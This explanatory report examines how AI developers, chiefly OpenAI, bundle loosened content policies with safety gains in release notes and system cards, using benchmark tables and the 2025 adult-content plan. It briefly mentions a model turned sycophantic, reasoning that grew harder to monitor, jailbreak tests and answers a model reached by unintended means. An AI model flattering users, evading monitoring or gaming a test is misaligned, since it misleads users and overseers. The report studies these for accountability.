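# Reporting loosened behaviour policies separately from safety improvements in AI model releases

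## What a model release changes and where the changes are reported

AI developers replace the models behind their chatbots every few weeks or months, and each replacement can change behaviour in many areas at once. A new model may respond better to a suicidal user and also write violent or sexual material that the old one refused to write. Developers often sum up such a release in one verdict, such as "the new model is safer". Bundling means shipping or announcing several behaviour changes together, so that readers see one verdict on all of them. The alternative is to list every change, measure each one, look for its cause and report it separately.

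A behaviour policy is a developer's rule for what its model should do or refuse in one area, such as sexual content or self-harm. A developer loosens a policy when it deliberately lets the model do something the earlier policy forbade or discouraged, and tightens it when it deliberately adds a restriction. A regression is a worse result than an earlier version's on the same measure, intended or not.

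### From a written rule to an answer

OpenAI publishes its main behaviour policies in the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), some of these are hard rules that users cannot override, such as the rule against helping anyone make a bomb. Others are defaults that instructions can override. For example, the Spec discourages abuse, but a user who asks for a roast should generally get one. OpenAI writes that it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only where it believes they are necessary. In one of its examples, the model should draft a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical justification.

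Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a constitution instead. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. It is written primarily for Claude to read, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec is written primarily for people.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that its models match its published policy. OpenAI writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour it is aiming for up to about three months ahead, and says that training can lag behind the Spec, accidentally teach something contrary to it, or generalise in unplanned ways. Anthropic commits in the preface to its constitution to being open about where Claude departs from what the company intends, including in system cards. A new sentence in a policy is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaved on the day the sentence appeared.

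Training is the main way a written policy shapes a model. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to produce synthetic training data and rank candidate responses. Developers can also use the system prompt, a set of instructions placed ahead of each conversation. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts the constitution at over 35,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree, and edited the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says of that edit that system prompts are easy to modify but affect outputs less than changes in post-training, the later stage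 of training that shapes how a model behaves.

A release can also change system-level safeguards, which are filters, classifiers and age checks outside the model that block or change what reaches the user. These safeguards can counteract a change in the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updates to ChatGPT that August, reports that the new GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the model it replaced on disallowed sexual content. OpenAI applied an additional safeguard to keep graphic erotic text from reaching users, and stricter protections for users it believed to be under 18. Tests of the model alone could therefore have led to different conclusions about the release than tests of ChatGPT.

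A single update can change several of these layers. In its 3 October 2025 update, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress more accurately and changed which model would receive sensitive conversations. Training also has side effects. A June 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes a new version of o4-mini that was intended only to improve the length of responses. OpenAI withdrew that version within a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags.

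Larger releases also mix gains and losses. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Instant against its predecessor in December 2025, the score for conversations about mental health rose from 0.883 to 0.995, while the score for hate fell from 0.897 to 0.802 and the score for harassment fell from 0.836 to 0.770. Higher scores are better in all three categories.

### Four kinds of document

The announcement is the post that customers, journalists and the general public are most likely to see. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for the model GPT-6 Astra, summarises the launch's safety in seven points. One is that Astra is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", a heading that covers harmful requests, needless refusals, high-severity conversations and users under 18. Another discloses that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. The post gives no scores for any category of harmful content,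 which are in the linked system card.

A release note is a short public entry that states what changed in a product or model on a given date. Its main readers are regular users and developers who build on the model, who want to know why its output has changed. Some entries cover only a change to the system prompt, such as the one on 22 January 2026, when OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Because the entries are short, they can leave out safety changes. The entry of 28 May 2026 on GPT-5.5 Instant is about style, pacing and the removal of an editing feature. In the card that OpenAI published that August, the model's May update, apparently the same one, scores 0.989 on disallowed sexual content, up from 0.836, and 0.797 on gore, up from 0.604. A user who relied on the notes would have missed these improvements, and would have missed a loosening just as easily.

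The system card, or model card, is the developer's document on a model's safety tests and safeguards, published at release. The people who work through it are researchers, auditors and specialist writers. Mowshowitz (2026), for example, published *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a long commentary on one such card, four days after the card came out. These readers have a lot to keep up with. For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI issued the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

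An addendum extends an earlier card to cover an update, sometimes weeks after the update is released. OpenAI described its October 2025 change for users in distress in a release note the same day, but published its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) more than three weeks later, on 27 October. Companies also revise cards after publication. OpenAI's Astra card opens with a dated change log, which includes a correction to health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists one "published or updated" date for each model, with no note beside it of what changed.

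The fourth document is the policy text, which comprises the Model Spec, the constitution and the usage policies that set out what customers may do with a model. OpenAI lists employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers as the Spec's intended readers. Of the four documents, only the policy text shows a loosening as a changed rule. Readers have to compare two versions to find the change, unless the developer publishes a summary of the revision, as OpenAI does in its release notes. The policy text contains no test results, so it cannot show how much the model's behaviour changed.

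### How a disallowed-content test works

Disallowed content is output that the developer's current policy forbids. To test for it, the developer collects conversations that invite a forbidden answer and sorts them into categories such as hate, self-harm or gore. The model writes the next response in each conversation. A grader, which may be a person but at OpenAI is normally another language model, then checks the response against the relevant policy. The score for a category is a simple fraction:

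score = responses that do not break the policy ÷ all responses graded

OpenAI called this score not_unsafe. By September 2026, in the Astra card, it had switched to "safe completion rate" and had the graders check the model's actions as well as its words. Both versions measure agreement with the policy the grader applies, so the score can change when the policy changes. The score also does not measure over-refusal, the refusal of requests that the policy allows, so a model that refused everything would score a perfect 1. OpenAI therefore ran separate tests on GPT-4.5 in early 2025 with harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

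How much the score can show depends on the conversations used in the test. By August 2025 OpenAI's models were close to perfect on its standard set, so small changes no longer showed up in the results. OpenAI replaced it with the Production Benchmarks, a harder set modelled on real use, with several languages and many turns per conversation. It built the new set around cases its existing models did not yet handle well.

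In August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.914 on disallowed sexual content, which means that about 86 in every 1,000 graded responses broke the policy. That error rate does not describe ordinary traffic, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and switched off the system-level safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) adds that the conversations are typically very long and already contain bad responses from earlier models, which the new model has to recover from, and likens them to a worst case.

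Test scores and live measurements can show opposite changes. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the Production Benchmarks for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. But it did better in early measurements on real traffic, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that result.

Outsiders can seldom make the second kind of measurement because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a substitute. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, had recent OpenAI models write a new final response to each, and compared the failure rates with OpenAI's production figures. The predictions were off by a factor of roughly three on average, which is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones but far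 too coarse to detect a drop of a few points between versions. For such small changes, the developer's benchmark is usually the best public evidence, if readers treat it as a comparison between versions and not as a rate of harm.

### What a changed score can mean

Suppose a developer tests two versions of its model on the same 200 difficult conversations about graphic violence. The old version, the baseline, passes 180 (a score of 0.90), and the new version passes 160 (0.80). If the two runs count as independent samples, the gap is about 2.8 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but there are at least four other possible explanations.

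The developer may have loosened its policy, for example by deciding that adults may have gory battle scenes in fiction and training the model to write them. If the grader still applies the old rule, it fails those scenes even though the model is doing what the developer intended.

The developer may instead have tightened the policy, for example by forbidding detailed descriptions of wounds even in news summaries, and updated the grader to enforce the new rule. The new version writes fewer such descriptions than the old one, but it has not fully learned the rule, so its score drops below a baseline that the developer measured under the more lenient policy.

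The third possibility is an unintended regression, in which the rule and the test stayed the same but training meant to make the model more agreeable also made it more willing to describe injuries. The fourth is that the model's behaviour did not change, but the developer switched to a harsher grader or more difficult test conversations, so the two scores no longer measure the same thing.

The number is 0.80 in all four cases. Only the developer can say with authority which case applies, and more than one may apply. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI traced some of the errors to the grader and attributed the rest to what looked like a regression on illicit activity. Small differences may also be noise. OpenAI gave that explanation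 for the main GPT-5 model's lower scores in three categories, but found the drops for threatening hate and for exploitative sexual content statistically significant.

Loosening a behaviour policy can be a good decision. A novelist has legitimate uses for a violent scene, and a rule that stops adults from getting one has a drawback, even if no safety score measures it. OpenAI made a similar case in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, arguing for the freedom to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions, while keeping guardrails against real harm. People will disagree about how permissive a model should be in a given area, but they can debate a change only if they can see that it was made.

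GPT-5.2 Instant is an example of how easily readers can miss loosened behaviour. In OpenAI's table of scores, the model's score for sexual content rose from 0.917 to 0.927. In a paragraph below the table, OpenAI disclosed that the model generally refused fewer requests for mature content, specifically sexualised text, and that the company had added safeguards in ChatGPT to mitigate this. The word "mitigate" suggests that the change was an unwelcome side effect, but OpenAI did not state whether any rule had changed.

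## Listing the changes in a release and deciding which belong together

The person reporting on a release needs a list of what changed before comparing any scores. A table is enough, with one row for each behaviour change and columns for the old rule, the new rule, the users affected, the developer's intent and the developer's reason.

The two rule columns should quote the policy text, with dates, where it exists. The column for users matters because the same permission carries different risks for different people. Letting adults read gory fiction and letting 14-year-olds read it are two changes, and they need two rows even if one policy sentence makes both. In the intent column, the writer records a loosening, a tightening or an unplanned side effect. An unintended regression also gets a row, with the same rule in both rule columns. The last column holds the developer's public reason for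 the change. If the developer gave none, the cell should read "not stated" so that readers can see the gap and ask about it.

### A loosening in a policy text

Filling in the rule columns can take care, even when the developer has published both rules. On 12 February 2025, OpenAI revised its rules on sexual and violent content. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, describes the company's earlier stance as a ban on all sexual content. Users and journalists have often quoted this sentence from the new text, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025): "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited".

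The Spec used "prohibited" for content that the model must never produce and had separate rules for other material, so the sentence does not permit everything else, as it seems to when read alone. The model was not to write erotica or extreme gore, except in science, history, news, creative work and other settings where such material is "appropriate". One of the worked examples narrows that exception. When a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, the model may refuse or write a scene that is not explicit, but an explicit scene breaks the rule. A short story is presumably a creative context, so the example is a better guide to the new rule than the exception is. Wilkins quotes a user who complained that ChatGPT still would not write explicit scenes although the policy said it could, but the model was following the February text when it refused.

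The row for this change would therefore record a modest loosening for erotica, with a larger one under consideration. OpenAI wrote in the same document that it was exploring how to let users and developers generate erotica and gore "in age-appropriate contexts". Many of them had requested this as a "grown-up mode".

OpenAI's blog post about the revised Spec presented the changes as a commitment to intellectual freedom and did not mention erotica or gore. It gave instructions for building a bomb and violations of personal privacy as examples of what the model should still refuse. OpenAI also reported that its models followed the Spec better than its best system from May 2024, but said some of the difference might come from changes to the policy itself. The company added that it would not write a blog post for every later update.

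The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* reports that the revision also addressed sycophancy. The revision therefore included at least two changes in different directions, one that let the model write more and one meant to stop it from flattering users. OpenAI did not use either change to justify the other, so a reporter can list them in separate rows. The decision is harder when a developer uses one change to justify another.

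### When an improvement justifies a loosening

A safety improvement justifies a loosening only if it reduces the risk that the loosening creates, and does so for the users who will get the loosened behaviour. To apply this test, a reader first names that risk, then checks whether the improvement lowers it for those users.

Suppose a developer starts to allow gory fiction and points out that its model now responds better to suicidal users. The main new risk is that children, or adults who did not want it, will see gore. Better responses to suicidal users don't reduce that risk, so they don't justify allowing gory fiction. A filter that keeps gore away from minors' accounts would be a reason to allow it, at least as far as children are concerned. But if the filter worked only in the developer's own app, it would not protect children who use the model through another company's product.

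An improvement can pass this test and still be too small to make the loosening safe, so the developer has to measure its effect. Loosening a policy can still be a good decision when the test fails. Adults' freedom to read and write what they like is one reason to do it, but the developer should then state that reason instead of citing an unrelated improvement.

### The announcement of 14 October 2025

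On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced several changes to ChatGPT in one post on X. *OpenAI Plans to Add Erotica to ChatGPT* (Romero, 2025) reproduces the text. Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He said the company would be able to "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" because it had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools. He also said that a new version with more personality would follow within weeks, and that in December, with fuller age checks, OpenAI would allow "even more, like erotica for verified adults".

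In a separate post, according to PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025), Altman added that users would not get erotica unless they asked for it. With the old rule on erotica taken from the February Spec, the inventory looks like this:

| Change | Old rule | New rule | Users affected | Intent | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | Not stated | ChatGPT may act like a friend or respond in a very human-like way | Anyone who asks for it | Loosening | Mental-health mitigations; the old limits made ChatGPT less enjoyable |
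| Erotica | No explicit erotica outside appropriate contexts | Erotica allowed from December | Verified adults who ask for it | Loosening | Age checks; "treat adult users like adults" |
| Other restrictions | Not stated | Relaxed "in most cases" | Not stated | Loosening | Mental-health mitigations and "new tools" |

The mitigations need a fourth row. Altman did not name them, but the likeliest candidate is the 3 October update for users in distress.

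The personality change passes the test of relevance because a chatbot that behaves like a friend may encourage emotional reliance, and OpenAI meant the October update to reduce responses that encourage it. Both changes also affect ordinary ChatGPT users. However, OpenAI had made the improvement in one model and was promising the new personality in another, so it still had to show that the improvement would carry over.

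The most obvious risk of allowing erotica is that minors will get access to it. Training a model to notice signs of psychosis does not help it tell a 15-year-old from a 25-year-old, so this part of the plan depended on age checks. Altman's sentence about erotica mentions age checks and not mental health, but it followed two paragraphs on mental health, and the words "even more" made it sound like the next step in the same process. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* reported that ChatGPT would allow a wider range of content, eventually including erotica, now that OpenAI had finished its work on mental health.

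Erotica carries a second risk, that adults will become attached to a chatbot they have sexual conversations with. In *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts erotic content in the same category as other emotional engagement with chatbots. The mental-health mitigations are relevant to this risk if they work in sexual conversations, which OpenAI had not shown. A New York Times investigation, excerpted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, reports that the company planned to ask a newly formed council of outside experts how erotica affects well-being, but it had announced the feature before getting an answer.

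### Altman's defence and the critics

The reaction was strong enough that Altman posted again the next day. He wrote that erotica was only "one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults". Futurism's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on OpenAI's Foray Into Smut* quotes most of the rest of the post, in which he said OpenAI would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, would still not allow things that harm others, and would treat users in a mental-health crisis "very different from users who are not". He also said that OpenAI was "not loosening any policies related to mental health" and was "not the elected moral police of the world", and he compared the plan to R-rated films.

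This explanation was better than the first post because it distinguished teenagers, adults in crisis and other adults. But it is hard to reconcile with the first post, where Altman said that the restrictions existed because of mental health and that OpenAI would relax most of them. The Independent's *ChatGPT creators respond to outrage over announcement it will start generating 'erotica'* reported both that OpenAI would relax safeguards meant to protect users' mental health and that Altman denied it. Perhaps Altman meant that OpenAI would lift the limits it had imposed on everybody but keep its rules for people in crisis. That would make the two posts consistent, but OpenAI would need a way to tell who is in crisis. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* (2025) pointed out that Altman did not explain how OpenAI would identify such users or what it would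 do differently for them.

The critics objected to different parts of the plan. Mark Cuban, an investor and television personality, did not see how OpenAI could "age gate successfully enough". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* that Cuban also doubted the feature was harmless to young adults, since nobody yet knows how addictive language models can be. Better age checks would address the first objection but not the second.

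Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, challenged the claim about mental health. In a New York Times essay quoted in Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*, Adler argued that the public should not have to rely on a company's own assurance that it had fixed such problems. Adler also explains there why OpenAI had banned erotic uses. According to DT Next's condensed version, *Moral hazard*, a customer's role-playing game built on OpenAI's technology had filled up with sexual stories, some involving children and some started by the AI. Adler did not object to erotica as such. The worry was that users were becoming intensely attached to chatbots, and that volatile sexual exchanges could be dangerous for those already struggling.

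By the time Adler's essay appeared, OpenAI had published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning. Adler welcomed the estimates as a first step but objected that the company gave no figures from earlier months, so nobody could tell whether things had improved. He proposed regular public reports on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter.

### What became of the adult-content plan

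OpenAI missed its December date, moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026 and then shelved the feature indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, describes several causes. Some investors thought the potential revenue was too small to justify the risk to the company's reputation. Some employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

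Both risks described above contributed to this outcome. The age-prediction system was not accurate enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that it mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and puts the number of underage users at 100 million a week. If that rate held across all of them, about 12 million minors a week would have counted as adults. OpenAI had told Nolan that it would default to the under-18 experience when it could not confidently confirm a user's age, but that precaution does not help when the system confidently classifies a minor as an adult. On attachment, OpenAI's well-being advisers unanimously opposed the feature, and one of them warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

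The October mitigations had solved neither problem. If OpenAI had published the inventory above in October 2025, with the evidence for each reason, the row for erotica would have shown an unfinished age check and an open question about attachment.

Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that the plan still had no launch date in September 2026 and that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content still applied. In the meantime, OpenAI had tightened its rules for minors. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes a version that the company began rolling out in August to every user it detects as under 18, in which the chatbot avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. Tightened rules need checking as much as loosened ones, since *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the non-profit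 Common Sense Media tested the product two months later and found that its guardrails did not work as promised.

### Which earlier version to compare with

OpenAI did ship the personality change, and it published measurements relevant to that change. The first appeared in its addendum on sensitive conversations on 27 October 2025, thirteen days after Altman's post. OpenAI said that it had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts and that the 3 October update had cut responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80%.

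The addendum does not explain how OpenAI calculated that range, and its benchmark scores give different figures. The emotional reliance score rose from 0.507 for the August version to 0.976 for the October one, so the share of failing responses fell by about 95%. Failures fell by about 90% on mental health, which here covers signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and by less than half on the two self-harm tests. These results support Altman's claim of progress on difficult test conversations, though unevenly. They do not cover age checks, since the category on sexual content about minors measures what the model writes, not who is reading it. The same tables also show small losses. The extremism score fell from 0.933 to 0.925, and the rate of made-up answers on a set of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

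GPT-5.1 Instant followed on 12 November, and OpenAI described it as more conversational than the earlier chat model. It appears to be the version with more personality that Altman had promised. The card compares it with both the August and the October versions of GPT-5 Instant, and in five categories the two comparisons lead to opposite verdicts:

| Category | August version | October version | GPT-5.1 Instant | Change since August | Change since October |
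|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 | +0.257 | −0.041 |
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 | +0.632 | −0.061 |
| Sexual content | 0.782 | 0.951 | 0.917 | +0.135 | −0.034 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.862 | 0.961 | 0.957 | +0.095 | −0.004 |
| Violent content | 0.829 | 0.953 | 0.938 | +0.109 | −0.015 |

The new model scored better than the August version in all five categories and worse than the October version in all five, so whether a report lists improvements or regressions depends on the baseline. OpenAI made both comparisons and called the new model "slightly worse" than the October version in four of the categories. It left out sexual content involving minors, where the score fell by only 0.004. "Slightly" describes the change in scores better than the change in failures. On emotional reliance, failing responses rose almost fourfold, from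 14 to 55 in every 1,000, though the test conversations were deliberately hard and the card does not give the number tested.

Early measurements on real traffic also suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant was worse than the October version on emotional reliance but slightly better on mental health, though OpenAI had low statistical confidence in both results. The new model still did better than the August version on emotional reliance in live use.

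The comparison with August shows whether ChatGPT had improved since the period when OpenAI was under criticism for its handling of distressed users, and it had, by a wide margin. *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, a commentary on the release, also reads the card as showing much bigger changes between August and October than in the move to GPT-5.1. The comparison with October shows what changed for users when the new model replaced the old one. It matters more for judging Altman's promise to relax restrictions safely, because it shows whether the gains survived the relaxation. Most of them did, though GPT-5.1 Instant lost about 14% of the improvement in emotional reliance and 9% of the improvement in mental health. OpenAI did not state whether the more conversational style caused these losses.

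The drops for sexual and violent content belong in separate rows. OpenAI had not launched its adult-content feature, and the card mentions no new permission in either area, so the intent entry for both should be "not stated".

A report should normally lead with a comparison to the version that users had immediately before the release, since the new model replaces it. It should also include an older, fixed baseline. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one can lose 0.01 four times in a row, describe each loss as slight and end up 0.04 lower. The fixed baseline can also make a fall look less alarming by showing that much of it is the loss of a recent gain. For example, the drop in GPT-5.2 Instant's score for hate took it back almost exactly to the October version's level (0.802 against 0.806).

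Sometimes the choice of baseline doesn't affect whether a score fell. In tests that combine text with images, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.960 on self-harm, down from 0.975 for the October version and 0.983 for the August version. OpenAI described the image results as generally on par with earlier models and singled out only the larger drop in GPT-5.1 Thinking, from 0.976 to 0.936.

All the versions in a comparison have to be scored on the same test. The August model's score for emotional reliance is 0.507 in the October addendum and 0.688 in the November card, although the model had not changed. Comparing GPT-5.1 Instant's 0.945 with the older figure would give an improvement of 0.438, while the card's own comparison gives 0.257. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve, but outsiders have little chance of working out what changed. Willison, in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum*, complains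 that the card gives "vanishingly little detail" about what the benchmarks test beyond the category names.

### Whether all changes in one model are related

One objection is that separate rows are artificial, because a single trained network produces everything a model writes and training aimed at one behaviour can alter others. On this view, all the changes in a release are related, and only a verdict on the whole model makes sense.

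It is true that training a model for one change can produce others, as the adult-content project shows. According to The Next Web, when OpenAI's engineers used training data that included sexual content, the models also produced unwanted scenes of bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out.

Two changes can have the same cause without either justifying the other, and the test is about justification. If training a model to write erotica also leads it to produce scenes of incest, neither change makes the other more acceptable. Such side effects are a reason to keep more rows in the list, because a developer who expects changes to spread has to look for them in areas it did not mean to change.

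The objection is stronger when a developer cannot get an improvement without the loosening. Training that makes a model less likely to turn away a suicidal user might also have that effect with someone who wants a violent story. If the developer has tried and failed to separate the two effects, it has a legitimate reason to accept the loosening, and the table should include that reason and describe what the developer tried. The developer may still be able to limit the effect with an extra safeguard outside the model, as OpenAI did for erotic text from GPT-5.6 Sol.

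A developer must decide once whether to ship a model, and it may reasonably decide that large gains for people in crisis outweigh somewhat more gore. That doesn't settle whether users could have had the gains without the added gore. The changes in the October announcement could be separated. By late 2025 ChatGPT's users could choose a "friendly" or "quirky" personality, but a year after the announcement they still could not get the erotica Altman had promised in the same post.

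## Keeping the measurement fixed when the policy changes

A comparison between two model versions is fair only if the developer gave both the same test, which includes the conversations and the behaviour policy that the grader applies. If a developer loosens a policy between two releases and grades each model under the policy in force at the time, the difference between the published scores reflects both the change in the model and the change in the policy. A reader who has only those two scores can't tell how much of the difference comes from each.

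### How a looser policy raises a score

Suppose a developer has stored 1,000 responses to difficult conversations about graphic violence. Under the old policy, 100 of them break the rules, which gives a score of 0.90. Half of those 100 are gory scenes in fiction, which the developer now decides to allow. When the grader applies the new policy to the same 1,000 responses, it finds only 50 violations, and the score rises to 0.95.

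The higher score accurately measures how often the model breaks the current policy, but it is misleading when the developer prints it beside the old 0.90 and calls the difference a safety improvement.

GPT-5.2 Instant may be a real example. OpenAI disclosed that the model refused fewer requests for sexualised text, yet its score for sexual content rose slightly. A looser policy would produce that combination, but so would a test set with few such requests, or a policy that had already allowed the additional text. OpenAI published one score per model, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

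### Scoring both models under both policies

The remedy is to grade the old and the new model under both the old and the new policy. An invented example:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| New model | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The new model scores worse than the old one under either policy, by 0.06 under the old policy and by 0.01 under the new one. But a developer that grades each model only under the policy in force at its release would publish 0.90 for the old model and 0.94 for the new one, which would look like an improvement.

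Writing S(model, policy) for a score, the developer can split the published change into a model part and a policy part:

published change = S(new model, new policy) − S(old model, old policy)

model part = S(new model, old policy) − S(old model, old policy)

policy part = S(new model, new policy) − S(new model, old policy)

The two parts always add up to the published change. Here the model part is 0.84 − 0.90 = −0.06 and the policy part is 0.94 − 0.84 = +0.10, which together give the published +0.04.

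The split also works in the other order. Measured on the old model, the policy part is 0.95 − 0.90 = +0.05, and the model part under the new policy is 0.94 − 0.95 = −0.01. The sum is again +0.04. The results differ between the two orders because 10 in every 100 of the new model's responses pass only under the new policy, compared with 5 in every 100 of the old model's. A developer that wants a single figure for each part can average the two orders, which gives −0.035 for the model and +0.075 for the policy, but the four scores are more informative and take little more space.

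The scores under the old and new policies also show what kind of change took place. If the new policy only removes restrictions, then out of every 100 responses, the old model wrote 5 that the developer now allows and 5 that it still forbids, while the new model wrote 10 and 6. Most of the fall in the score under the old policy therefore comes from responses that the developer now permits and may have trained the model to write. Someone who thinks the loosening was a mistake will count the whole fall as harm, while someone who agrees with it will look only at the increase from 5 to 6, which could be chance. With 1,000 conversations per model, treated as independent samples, the gap of 0.01 under the new policy is about one standard error, and the gap of 0.06 under the old policy is about four.

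The method needs only two sets of responses to produce four scores, because each model answers the test conversations once and the developer grades the stored responses twice. Anthropic used the same technique to correct a result in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of how well a model finds obscure facts on the web. Anthropic had improved its method for detecting answers that the model reached by unintended means, and the new method flagged nine more answers. Anthropic marked those nine as wrong without running the model again, and published both the old score, 74.72%, and the new one, 74.01%. Since the answers were the same, the whole difference comes from the checking. The correction was partial because Anthropic re-verified only the best-scoring of its single-agent set-ups.

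For a behaviour policy, the developer also has to keep the same grading model and change only the policy text it applies. If the developer wants a better grading model too, it can make that change separately and report the effect as a third part. People should check a sample of the verdicts under each policy, because a grader tuned to the new rules may apply the old ones badly.

### The same models in successive cards

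OpenAI's 2026 system cards show how much scores can change when the measurement is not fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) gave Production Benchmark scores for three models, and its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) gave scores for the same three again. "Nonviolent illicit behaviour" means help with wrongdoing that involves no violence.

| Category | Model | March | May | Difference |
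|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.656 | 0.907 | +0.251 |
| | GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.832 | 0.947 | +0.115 |
| | GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.921 | 0.927 | +0.006 |
| Graphic violence (March), gore (May) | GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.889 | 0.844 | −0.045 |
| | GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.852 | 0.766 | −0.086 |
| | GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.781 | 0.867 | +0.086 |

GPT-5.1 Instant's failures on nonviolent illicit behaviour fell from 344 per 1,000 responses in the March card to 93 in the May card, although two newer models had already succeeded it. The ranking of GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant also reversed between the cards. On nonviolent illicit behaviour, GPT-5.3 Instant led by 0.089 in March but trailed by 0.020 in May. On graphic violence, it trailed by 0.071 in March but led by 0.101 in May.

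The last column rules out a simple conversion between the cards' scores. If the May test were just easier, all three models should have gained similar amounts on nonviolent illicit behaviour, but their gains range from almost nothing to a quarter of the scale.

OpenAI does not state how much of the difference in scores comes from changed policies, changed graders, different prompts or updated model versions. In both cards it wrote that comparison scores came from the latest versions of the older models and might "vary slightly" from the values at launch, but a difference of 0.251 is more than slight.

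Answer lengths suggest that at least one model had changed. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, GPT-5.3 Instant's answers averaged 2,140 characters in March and 1,724 in May, about a fifth less. OpenAI had also updated its implementation of HealthBench in the meantime, but that alone should have affected GPT-5.2 Instant too, and its answers only went from 2,101 to 2,145 characters. Most likely, OpenAI tested a newer version of GPT-5.3 Instant in May. In the web edition of the March card, OpenAI identified the version of GPT-5.3 Instant it had measured as the one shipped on 26 February 2026. If it had dated every model in every table this way, readers could have ruled out or confirmed one of the four explanations.

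Chance may also have contributed to the reversal on graphic violence, since OpenAI reported in March that GPT-5.3 Instant's drop in that category had low statistical significance.

The August card has a third set of scores. GPT-5.5 Instant's hate score rose from 0.827 in May to 1.000, while its gore score fell from 0.703 to 0.604. A model update is a less convincing explanation here, because OpenAI listed the May and June updates in separate columns, so the plain "GPT-5.5 Instant" column is presumably the launch version.

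Comparing scores published at different times can mislead. On the self-harm tests that combine text with images, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.982 in May and the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.923 in August, an apparent fall of 0.059. But the August table lists GPT-5.5 Instant at only 0.868, so GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.055 higher on the same test.

In August, OpenAI warned that scores from earlier cards should generally not be considered "directly comparable" with the latest results unless they appear in the new table, because policies, graders, datasets, evaluations and other details of measurement change over time. OpenAI had given a nearly identical warning in July, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and repeated it in September. Google similarly explains in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards, because it had refined its automated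 evaluations to reduce grading errors and had updated its sets of queries.

The warnings are correct and much better than "may vary slightly", but they leave outsiders without a long-term record. A reader who follows them can compare a model only with the few predecessors in the same table, and can't tell whether OpenAI's models have become more or less permissive about gore over two years. OpenAI could answer that question because it has the old models, policies and conversations.

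### Merged, renamed and retired measures

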